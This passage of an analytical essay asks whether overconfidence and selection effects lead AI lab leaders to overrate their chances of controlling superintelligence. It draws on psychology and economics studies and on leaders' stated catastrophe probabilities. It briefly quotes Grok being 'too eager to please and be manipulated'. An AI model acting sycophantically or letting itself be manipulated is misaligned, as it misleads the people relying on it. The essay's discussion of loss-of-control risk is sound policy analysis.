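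Overprecision can also inflate c. Suppose engineers estimate that their safeguards are 20 points stronger than necessary on some scale, and believe the errors in such estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. They would then be about 98% sure the safeguards will hold. If the true standard deviation is 25 points, they should be only about 79% sure. If they had estimated a 20-point shortfall instead, the same overprecision would have made them too pessimistic.

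### Hard tasks lower people's view of their rank

Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question quizzes that ranged from easy to very hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of another participant chosen at random, and they earned more for accurate estimates. The last column of the table shows by how many points the students overestimated their lead over the other participant. A negative number means they underestimated it.

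| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overrating of lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores but thought others had beaten them. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Psychologists call the reversal in people's estimates of their own scores the hard-easy effect.

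Moore and Healy explain both patterns by people's imperfect knowledge of their own performance and even poorer knowledge of others'. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz, but it is hard and she gets 1. She has a rough sense that it went badly, so she guesses 2. She knows less about how others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, perhaps 3. If the others also scored about 1, she has overestimated her score and underrated her rank. But she may have made the best possible use of her evidence, in which case she has not misjudged anything in the sense defined earlier.

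Controlling a superintelligence is presumably very hard. If AI leaders reacted to it as the students did to hard quizzes, they would rate c too high and r higher still. Suppose c and r are both really 0.3, but a leader believes c is 0.5 and r is 0.6. Abstaining then looks better than racing, by 58.5 to 53, so these errors, which are typical of hard tasks, would keep the leader out of the race. But abstaining, which is really worth only 31.5, also looks slightly better than the coordinated slowdown, valued at 56. The leader would therefore see no need for an agreement that everyone badly needs.

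Overprecision was more consistent, with students too sure of themselves at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy took the narrowest range of scores to which each student gave about a 90% chance, and found that it contained the true score only 73% of the time. This rose from 55% before students saw the quiz to 86% after they had taken it, so experience with the particular task helped a great deal, but nobody has yet had that experience with superintelligence.

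### Owners who expected to succeed

People who start businesses are much less modest than the students about how they rank against others. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, the owners gave their own business an 8.1 in 10 chance of succeeding and "any business like yours" a 5.9 in 10 chance. A third were certain they would succeed, 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar firms, and 5% thought they were worse. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

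The well-prepared owners were hardly more optimistic than the rest. Education, experience, partners, starting capital and several other factors together explained about 1% of the variation in how owners rated their chances. Starting a business that will probably fail can be sensible if success would pay enough, but owners who put their chances at 8 in 10 did not think they were taking that risk.

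The survey has some weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues did not yet know which firms would succeed, and they let the owners define "success". A business that changes hands may have been a success for the owner who sold it. The median owner had also been in business for a year already, and people tend to talk up a choice once they have made it. Cooper and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the owners' optimism, so the same people might have been less optimistic before they invested their savings. Lab leaders' estimates of c today have the same problem, because the leaders are already committed.

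The owners' estimates for similar businesses were much closer to the historical record than their estimates for their own. Likewise, a lab leader's view of how well a comparable company would keep control may be a better guide to c than their view of their own company, unless rivalry distorts their view of the other company.

### Forgetting that rivals are skilled too

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tried to separate confidence in one's skill from a taste for risk. Groups of players repeatedly chose whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and each entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10. Chance determined the ranks in half the rounds, and performance on puzzles or a trivia quiz determined them in the rest. A taste for risk alone would give players no reason to enter more often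 when the ranks depended on skill.

The players entered more often when their ranks depended on skill rather than chance. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) reports that entrants in the original experiment together made an average of $16.87 a round when chance determined the ranks, and lost an average of $1.56 when skill did. Each surplus entrant cost the group $10, so the difference amounts to nearly two extra entrants a round. The players' forecasts of how many people would enter suggest that they expected the crowding but thought they would do better than the other entrants.

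The gap was widest among people who had signed up knowing that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. As a group, they made $13.96 a round when ranks were random and lost $13.13 when ranks were based on skill. They seem to have overlooked that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason, an error called reference group neglect. A lab leader could make the same error by citing the company's brilliant researchers as grounds for a high w when each of the main rivals has them too.

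But the result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men, so Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women. Entrants together made $29.27 a round when ranks were random and $26.15 when they were based on skill. A difference at least that large would appear about 19% of the time even if skill made no difference. Recruiting people for their skill did not widen the gap, and a second experiment, based on addition problems, found no effect of skill. The original sessions' larger share of men does not clearly make them a better guide to the heads of frontier labs, most of whom are men. In the replication, men who had signed up for a contest of skill entered only slightly more often than other men, and chance could explain the difference. People may also prefer to bet on things they feel competent at, which would increase entry without anyone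 overrating their skill.

*Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) helps explain how people stay confident in a difficult business. In its second experiment, 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose to compete for a prize on one of the two or take a small gamble instead. Of these, 64% chose to compete on the easy quiz and 21% on the hard one. People tended to compete where they thought they had beaten others, but their estimates of their own scores did not predict their choice.

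The 33 people who chose the hard contest believed that they had got 5.3 answers right on average and that the typical participant had got 5.1. They actually got 2.3, and the average for all participants was 1.9. They were right that they had done better than the rest, and if anything slightly underestimated their lead, but they greatly overestimated how well everyone had done, including themselves. Someone who enters a hard field such as frontier AI could similarly be right that their company is safer than a competitor but badly wrong about how safe either company is.

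Cain and colleagues also asked half of the participants to estimate everybody's scores and choices before choosing a contest themselves. It made no difference, with 65% of this group choosing the easy contest, compared with 64% of the others. Most of those who chose the easy contest would have had higher expected winnings in the hard one. A leader who considers the competition before deciding may still misjudge it in the same way.

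### Finance chiefs, chief executives and lottery tickets

Experience at the top of a large company does not seem to eliminate overprecision. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey spent years asking American chief financial officers to forecast the stock market's return and give a range they were 80% sure would contain it. The return fell outside those ranges far more often than the roughly one time in five expected from well-calibrated forecasters.

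These finance chiefs resemble AI leaders more than students do, since they are senior and well informed and make forecasts as part of their work. But all the executives surveyed at the same time were forecasting the same market, so a single crash could make thousands of them wrong together, and there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The wording of a question also affects how overprecise people appear, although Moore and Healy note that in the research they reviewed, it changed only the degree of overprecision and never produced underprecision.

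Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to stock options in their company long after a cautious investor would have cashed them in. Investment at these executives' companies depended more heavily on how much cash was on hand, and the executives were more likely to buy other companies. An advantage of this measure is that it uses executives' choices about their own money rather than survey answers. But an executive might also keep options because of inside information, a taste for risk or a wish to reassure shareholders. Malmendier and Tate argue against inside information because the executives did not generally profit from waiting.

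This measure would be hard to apply to AI founders, because many of them also have reason to keep their shares for the voting power. Even where it works, it doesn't show which kind of overconfidence is involved. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, warns against explaining a disastrous merger with evidence that most people think they drive better than average. That evidence shows overplacement, while the merger may have come from overestimation. Surveys of shopkeepers may likewise measure a different kind of overconfidence from any that drives an AI race.

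Ellen Langer's experiments in the 1970s bear more directly on c. She found that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more money to sell it than people who had been handed one, although the tickets were equally likely to win. She called the tendency to feel in control of chance events the illusion of control. But her ticket holders might have grown attached to their choice without believing that it improved their odds. According to Moore and Healy's review, later research also found that people tend to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot.

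That pattern arises partly because someone with no control at all can only overestimate it. Similarly, almost any mistake about c, the real chance of controlling a superintelligence, will be an overestimate if c is close to zero and an underestimate if it is close to one. The illusion of control is therefore a concern mainly if control really would be weak, so it cannot be used to show that control would be weak.

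### A laboratory race between speed and safety

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people choose between speed and safety, which nobody had to do in the studies so far. They paired participants online to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. After each round from the fifth on, the race had a 20% chance of ending. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied won 50 points each.

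A player who won or tied a race risked a "setback", which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of average length, nine rounds, if neither player ever changed their choice.

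| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the better choice is to match the rival, as in a stag hunt. Real players could change their choice every round, which complicates the game. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. Starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival's last move did best at 60%, while starting with Safe and then copying did better at 90%.

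The analysis covers 338 people, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The data supported neither Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, nor their prediction that each person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would help to predict their choices.

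The rival's last move mattered much more. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same more than doubled. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, being a step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a similar analysis that left out players' first moves, it was not significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

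The screen showed players their current risk of a setback in every round, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain their choices. They tended to match a reckless rival, which fits the view that AI developers are caught in a collective trap. Their response to the risk itself is harder to defend, because they took no more care in the 90% condition than in the 60% condition, even though the expected earnings of two players who always chose Unsafe fell from about 27 to about 7. The leader of an AI company could similarly know the odds of losing control and still give them too little weight.

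The experiment's stakes were much smaller than those of the real race. A player who fell behind in the experiment was also safe from a setback, whereas a loss of control at one AI lab would endanger its rivals too.

### Would AI leaders make the same errors?

People often learn to judge their chances by seeing how earlier judgments turned out. AI leaders get plenty of feedback on whether a new model performs as they expected, but none on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. More feedback might help less than one would hope. Moore and Healy told students their correct scores after every quiz, but the students' estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over 18 rounds.

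The leaders are also unusual. Nearly half of the owners in the survey by Cooper and colleagues ran retail businesses, and few founders have built companies like OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Past success could justify a high estimate of w, but it is weaker evidence about c, because making a model more capable and keeping a superintelligence under control are different tasks. People often underestimate themselves at things they do well, so a leader might underestimate the next model's abilities while overestimating the odds of controlling much later models.

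We also can't safely infer a leader's error about control from errors in other areas. Li (2024) compared people's confidence in forecasting baseball, solving abstract puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement did not carry over reliably from one task to another. Overprecision may be a more stable trait, depending on how researchers measure it. It also appeared at every level of difficulty in Moore and Healy's quizzes, and among experienced finance chiefs. We therefore have more reason to expect overprecision in AI leaders than the other two kinds, but these findings don't show how far off their estimates are.

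Frontier labs, unlike new shopkeepers, can also consult safety researchers, people who test models for dangerous abilities, and professional forecasters. Cooper and colleagues similarly advised small-business owners to consult outsiders who could judge their prospects with some detachment. Lab staff who own shares in the company, or who joined because they believed in its approach, are less detached. Averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. Leaders also have to listen to the advice they get. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's managers rated the shuttle as far safer than many of its engineers did.

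These differences make it unwise to correct a leader's c by subtracting a survey figure. Owners rated their own firm's chances 2.2 in 10 higher than those of similar firms, but that gap doesn't show how much Altman or Amodei overrates his company. The research is more useful for deciding what to ask them: how wide their range for c is, what evidence would change it, and whether they would accept the same reasoning from a rival. There is also reason to expect their errors to be larger than an average founder's, because the people most optimistic about a risky project are the most likely to go ahead with it.

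### When overconfidence pays

Some overconfidence may be useful. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled individuals who compete for resources without knowing exactly how strong their rivals are. An individual who claims a resource alone gets it without a fight. If two individuals claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Overconfident individuals get into some fights they lose, but they also pick up resources that more cautious rivals leave unclaimed. If the resources are valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting, overconfident individuals do better than accurate ones, and the trait spreads.

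This depends on people claiming a resource only when they think they are the stronger side. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 2 by fighting, whoever wins. Someone with a 30% chance of winning still gains 1 on average by fighting (0.3 × 10 − 2). A person who could work this out would claim the prize even knowing they were probably the weaker side, so they would not need a false belief about their strength.

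Confidence can help in other ways. Half of the business owners in the 1985 survey worked 60 hours a week or more, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that optimism may have kept them going and even improved their chances. In AI, a confident founder may find it easier to raise money, recruit researchers and discourage competitors, all of which raises w. Harder work might also raise c if the company puts it into safety, but discouraging competitors does not make a model easier to control.

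The case for adaptive overconfidence also depends on losses being survivable. Evolution can favour a reckless trait because many individuals take the gamble, and the descendants of the winners replace the losers. A founder whose company fails can usually start another. A permanent loss of control would allow no second attempt, and if it also reached those who had won their own gambles, their gains could not make up for it. Even small risks of such a loss add up, since someone who takes a 5% risk of permanent ruin 20 times has only about a 36% chance of avoiding it. A leader who has won a long series of business gambles may therefore have learned a level of confidence that worked when failure was survivable but is much too high when it is permanent.

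## Why the most optimistic developers tend to be the ones who proceed

Even if the leaders of frontier labs are no more overconfident by temperament than anyone else, the field could still act on estimates that are far too optimistic. Most people who considered building superintelligence and thought it a bad bet are doing something else. The people still deciding whether to build it are those who estimated high odds of controlling and benefiting from it, and some of them overestimated those odds.

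### The unilateralist's curse

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants overran the country. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the member who thinks most highly of it, no matter how many others hold back.

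In this model, each member of a group wants to act only if acting would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the true value of acting, so each member makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to build something whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer proceeds only if its error is above +1, which makes its estimate positive. That happens about 16% of the time, so each developer has an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one proceeds about 58% of the time. With ten developers, the figure is about 82%.

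The developers' estimates in this example are right on average, and no developer is reckless or selfish. But the highest of the five estimates is typically slightly above zero, and it alone determines whether anyone proceeds. If the five followed a majority vote, they would proceed by mistake only about 3% of the time.

The curse can also block a good agreement. If a slowdown has a true value of +1 but any of five developers can break it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly think it harmful and refuse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

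Real developers' errors are correlated because they read the same papers and use similar safety methods. The table gives the chance that at least one developer wrongly proceeds when the true value is −1.

| Developers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a weaker remedy, because a vote among developers who all make the same mistake is no better than one developer's opinion. A shared bias makes things worse. If every developer overrates the project by half a point, on top of its independent error, a single developer wrongly proceeds 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat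 optimism bias as a separate problem from the curse, but a field can easily suffer from both.

A careful developer would also ask why the others were holding back. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five developers forms an impression that is right 75% of the time. A developer with a favourable impression should be 75% sure that the project is good. If that developer learned that the other four had unfavourable impressions, it should be less than 4% sure.

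*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, explains why this reasoning does not remove the problem. If every developer held back out of respect for the others' judgment, nobody could tell from their restraint what they thought. The post's equations imply that a developer with a favourable impression should proceed about three times in seven. The chance that somebody builds a harmful project then falls from 76% to 43%, but a good project has a 14% chance of never being built. A majority vote would be wrong only 10% of the time, whether the project was harmful or good.

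AI developers can't learn much from other companies' restraint, because most of it is invisible. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to do something only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A company that rejected frontier AI on those grounds in 2016 has no frontier lab today, so a poll of frontier labs would leave it out. Many other companies have no frontier lab because they lacked the money or talent, so their absence isn't evidence about the risk.

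Rendall and colleagues think the curse may apply to superintelligence, with the least cautious party determining the outcome. The curse fits the start of a race better than the middle. The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world, whereas developers also want to win. Once one developer has started, the others can no longer prevent the danger by abstaining, so even those with accurate beliefs may join. A single overoptimistic developer might therefore be enough to start a race among developers who mostly judge the odds correctly.

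Institutions often keep such errors in check. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Society also benefits from entrepreneurs who are wrong about their own chances. But Armstrong thinks the curse is a serious problem for technologies that are new, under-regulated and have a small chance of causing enormous harm, and he counts future AI among them.

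### Overpaying for the prize

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the equivalent problem in auctions, the winner's curse, in 1971. When companies bid for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 a jar even though the students as a group had underestimated the value.

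A sensible bidder asks what the jar is probably worth if everyone else has valued it less, and lowers the bid accordingly. The more rivals there are, the more cautious the bidder should be. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, players made money in smaller groups, but bid more aggressively and lost money in groups of six or seven. In a similar study, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students.

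AI developers face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend on chips and data centres. The biggest spenders tend to be those with the highest estimates of V, the value of winning, or of their chance of winning. But they pay whether or not they win, unlike bidders at an ordinary auction, and competition alone can make them overspend. In *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) model, firms invest about 50% more than is socially efficient because they are competing for a few dominant positions, even if no firm misjudges the prize. Fortune (2026) reports a similar BIS warning that competitive spending could push the AI sector's total payoffs below its investment costs.

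Thaler also considers a bidder who understands the winner's curse when its rivals do not. If it bids less, it will win very few auctions. It may do better to explain the problem to its rivals so that they all bid less, as the Atlantic Richfield engineers did by publishing their paper. A lab leader who thinks rivals underestimate the danger of AI has a similar reason to warn them publicly while staying in the race.

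Richard Roll applied the winner's curse to company takeovers in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986). A potential buyer bids for a listed company only if it values the company above its market price. If the market price is about right, most valuations that lead to bids are too high. According to Thaler's review, shareholders in the companies being bought gain substantially, while the buyers gain little or nothing.

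A disappointing takeover doesn't prove hubris, because the buyer might have done even worse by letting a competitor win. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) addressed this by comparing the winners and losers of close bidding contests. The two groups' share returns had moved together for three years before the merger, but the losers outperformed the winners by 24% over the three years after it.

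De Bodt, Cousin and Roll (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests*, examined 1,935 American takeovers and concluded that buyers offered more, on average, than would maximise their expected profit. They found evidence that conflicts of interest between executives and shareholders contributed. They found only indirect evidence for the winner's curse, and they cite two earlier studies that do not support it. If the same is true of AI developers, some of the overspending may reflect what leaders want for themselves rather than a mistake about what superintelligence is worth.

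Superintelligence has no market price against which to check an estimate. The nearest equivalent is the range of outside estimates of the risk, and a developer that proceeds because it thinks the risk is much lower is claiming to know better than most outsiders. People disagree very widely about AI, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Investment Banks’ Disagreement over Valuation Contributes to the Winner’s Curse* (2021) explains that the more people disagree about a company's value, the more likely the winning bidder is to overpay.

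### Who founds, funds and leaves a lab

Under the payoff formula, with the values used earlier, racing is worthwhile only if a company's chance of keeping control, c, is above 72%. Suppose the evidence supports 65%, and would-be founders' estimates average the same, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About a quarter of them would put c above 72% and start a company, and those who did would have an average estimate of about 78%. Selection would therefore make the founders about 13 points too optimistic, even though the people who considered founding a lab were right on average.

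Investors also select themselves. Thaler cites the economist Edward Miller's argument that a share's owners tend to be the people most optimistic about it. Pessimists can push down a listed company's share price by borrowing shares and selling them, but they have few ways to bet against a private company. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew as private companies, funded by people who believed in them.

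Resignations can also make a lab more optimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes how several safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading labs in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. More resigned in 2026. Suppose ten researchers put c at 45%, 50% and so on up to 90%, an average of 67.5%. If the three most pessimistic leave, the average rises to 75% without anybody changing their mind.

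Those who stay may also become more confident for poor reasons. Someone whose career and fortune depend on a company stands to lose a lot by concluding that it should stop. Armstrong describes how researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them responded to criticism by relying on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and naturally defended their own line of work.

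Success can also make people overconfident. Thaler notes that successful takeover bidders had beaten the market by 14.3% over the 460 days ending shortly before the merger, and suggests that some mistook luck for good management. Years of rapid progress could make the head of an AI lab overconfident in a similar way.

### Why build something that might kill you?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its developers. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, they try to explain why anyone would build it. They think high salaries and the belief that someone else will build it anyway are part of the reason, but that ordinary human error is a bigger part.

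The examples start with people harmed by their own work or beliefs. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Isaac Newton suffered mercury poisoning from his alchemy. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning while insisting the lead was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whose ideas helped others dispute the link between smoking and lung cancer, was a smoker who died of colon cancer.

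These cases show that brilliant people can ignore a danger to themselves, but only Valier clearly died of his work. Long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers, which implies about a 28% chance that smoking caused Fisher's cancer. Midgley survived his lead poisoning and died years later in a harness of ropes and pulleys that he had designed after polio disabled him. He is a better example of denial, because Sutton points out in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* that people had long known lead was toxic. But most of the harm from his work fell on others.

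Yudkowsky and Soares also picked these examples because the inventors came to harm. To find out how often inventors ignore such dangers, one would also have to count those who noticed the danger and stopped.

Midgley and Fisher denied the danger, whereas several AI leaders openly acknowledge it. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this difference and suggest that people in AI have become used to extreme risks. For over two decades, anaesthetists tolerated a death rate more than a hundred times today's because it was low by the standards of medicine at the time. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's lowest figure for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 10%, is at least 10,000 times higher. The comparison with bridges is incomplete, because an engineer who refuses to build a bridge prevents that bridge from collapsing,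 while a lab that stops may leave the danger from AI almost unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many leaders only half believe their own warnings. They cite Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime, and they see no horror or grief in it. Tone is weak evidence, since people often joke about things that frighten them. This explanation is also hard to refute, because a leader who denies the danger counts as deluded and one who admits it counts as not really believing it. Yudkowsky and Soares present much of it as a guess.

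Their claim that leaders become attached to appealing but inadequate plans is easier to check. Musk hoped to make AI safe by making it seek the truth. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* contrasts that hope with his admission that his company's model, Grok, had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". This failure should make Musk less confident in the plan, although one failed model doesn't refute it.

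Competition won't necessarily remove reckless companies either. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Volkswagen and Boeing remained giants after the emissions scandal and the 737 MAX crashes. A developer with weak controls could likewise stay competitive until those controls failed.

### Founders who were worried

Yudkowsky and Soares think the people who genuinely understood the threat did not start AI companies. An obvious reply is that some people started them because they were worried. Musk had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders say that avoiding AI's dangers was one of their main reasons for starting the company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board and safety committee of a frontier lab. According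 to Axios, he expects that people "will permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build unless alignment improves first.

People who expect AI to remain weak have little reason to fear it or devote a career to it, so a belief in its power could bring unusually hopeful and unusually worried people to the same companies. This is a good reply to the claim that the labs select for cheerfulness, but the decision to race depends mainly on the gap between c and r, a rival's chance of keeping control. A worried person who starts a lab probably believes it will be safer than its rivals, or that staying out would make no difference. People who are just as worried but believe neither are more likely to work on safety elsewhere or campaign against the race. The labs can therefore select for people who are worried about AI and also for people who overestimate how safe they are relative to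 their rivals.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story shows how worry about a rival can lead someone to start a dangerous project. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a powerful explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany might be working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

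Existing surveys don't show which kind of selection is stronger. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and about 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their greatest worry. The share was similar in universities and industry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is some evidence against strong selection in either direction, but "industry" covers far more than frontier labs, and a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think it is. Safety specialists aren't a neutral benchmark either, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become safety leaders, as a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out.

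Researchers could test this better by asking everyone offered a job at a frontier lab to estimate c and r before deciding, then comparing those who accept with those who decline. If optimism does more than worry to lead people to join, those who accept will give a higher c or a wider gap between c and r. If worry does more, they will expect more danger overall than equally skilled people who decline.

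Surveying the same employees every year, including those who leave, would help separate selection from motivated belief. If employees with large shareholdings became more confident than colleagues who saw the same evidence but owned little, their financial interest would be a likely cause. There are too few founders for this kind of statistical comparison, but emails and memos from before a company existed can show what its founders believed when they had less to lose.

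## The odds of losing control that lab leaders state, beside outside forecasts

Several lab leaders have given a probability of an AI catastrophe, but they rarely give separate odds for their own company and for a rival. Their estimates are mostly higher than those of outside forecasters, though one would expect lower estimates from people who overrate their own controls. However, the estimates cover different events and periods, and hardly any is an estimate of c, the chance that the leader's own company keeps control if it is first.

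### What leaders and their researchers have said

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's original estimate, a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". News reports often describe this figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but his wording could include a disaster that most people survive, or one that people cause by misusing AI. When asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He repeated the 10–25% range in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, this time for a collapse of civilisation, according to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

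In July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

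Some researchers at the labs are more specific. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was over 10%. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios reported. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

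| Who | When | Odds | Event (or view, if no number) | By when | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilisation collapses | Not stated | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025 | 20% | AI causes human "annihilation" | Not stated | TIME |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low"; declined to give a number | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | TMZ |
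| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | 2025 | No number | Is optimistic, but calls the underlying risk "pretty high" | – | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023 | No number | Signed the statement on extinction risk | – | TIME |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | No number | Thinks spreading AI widely will keep it under control | – | TIME |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2025 | No number | Calls the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd" | – | Gizmodo |
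| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Axios |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Humans go extinct, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | By October 2026 | About 50% | Humans go extinct | Not stated | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

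Some critics think nobody should state such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a probability implies expertise, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support the 10% figure. They are right that these numbers are not measurements. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But a leader who refuses to give a number still acts on an estimate. Altman's decision to keep building, for example, depends on how he rates OpenAI's chance of keeping control, c, against a rival's, r.

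### What outsiders expect

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

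A year earlier, from June to October 2022 according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. That encourages careful thought, but it also rewards agreement with the crowd, which may be wrong.

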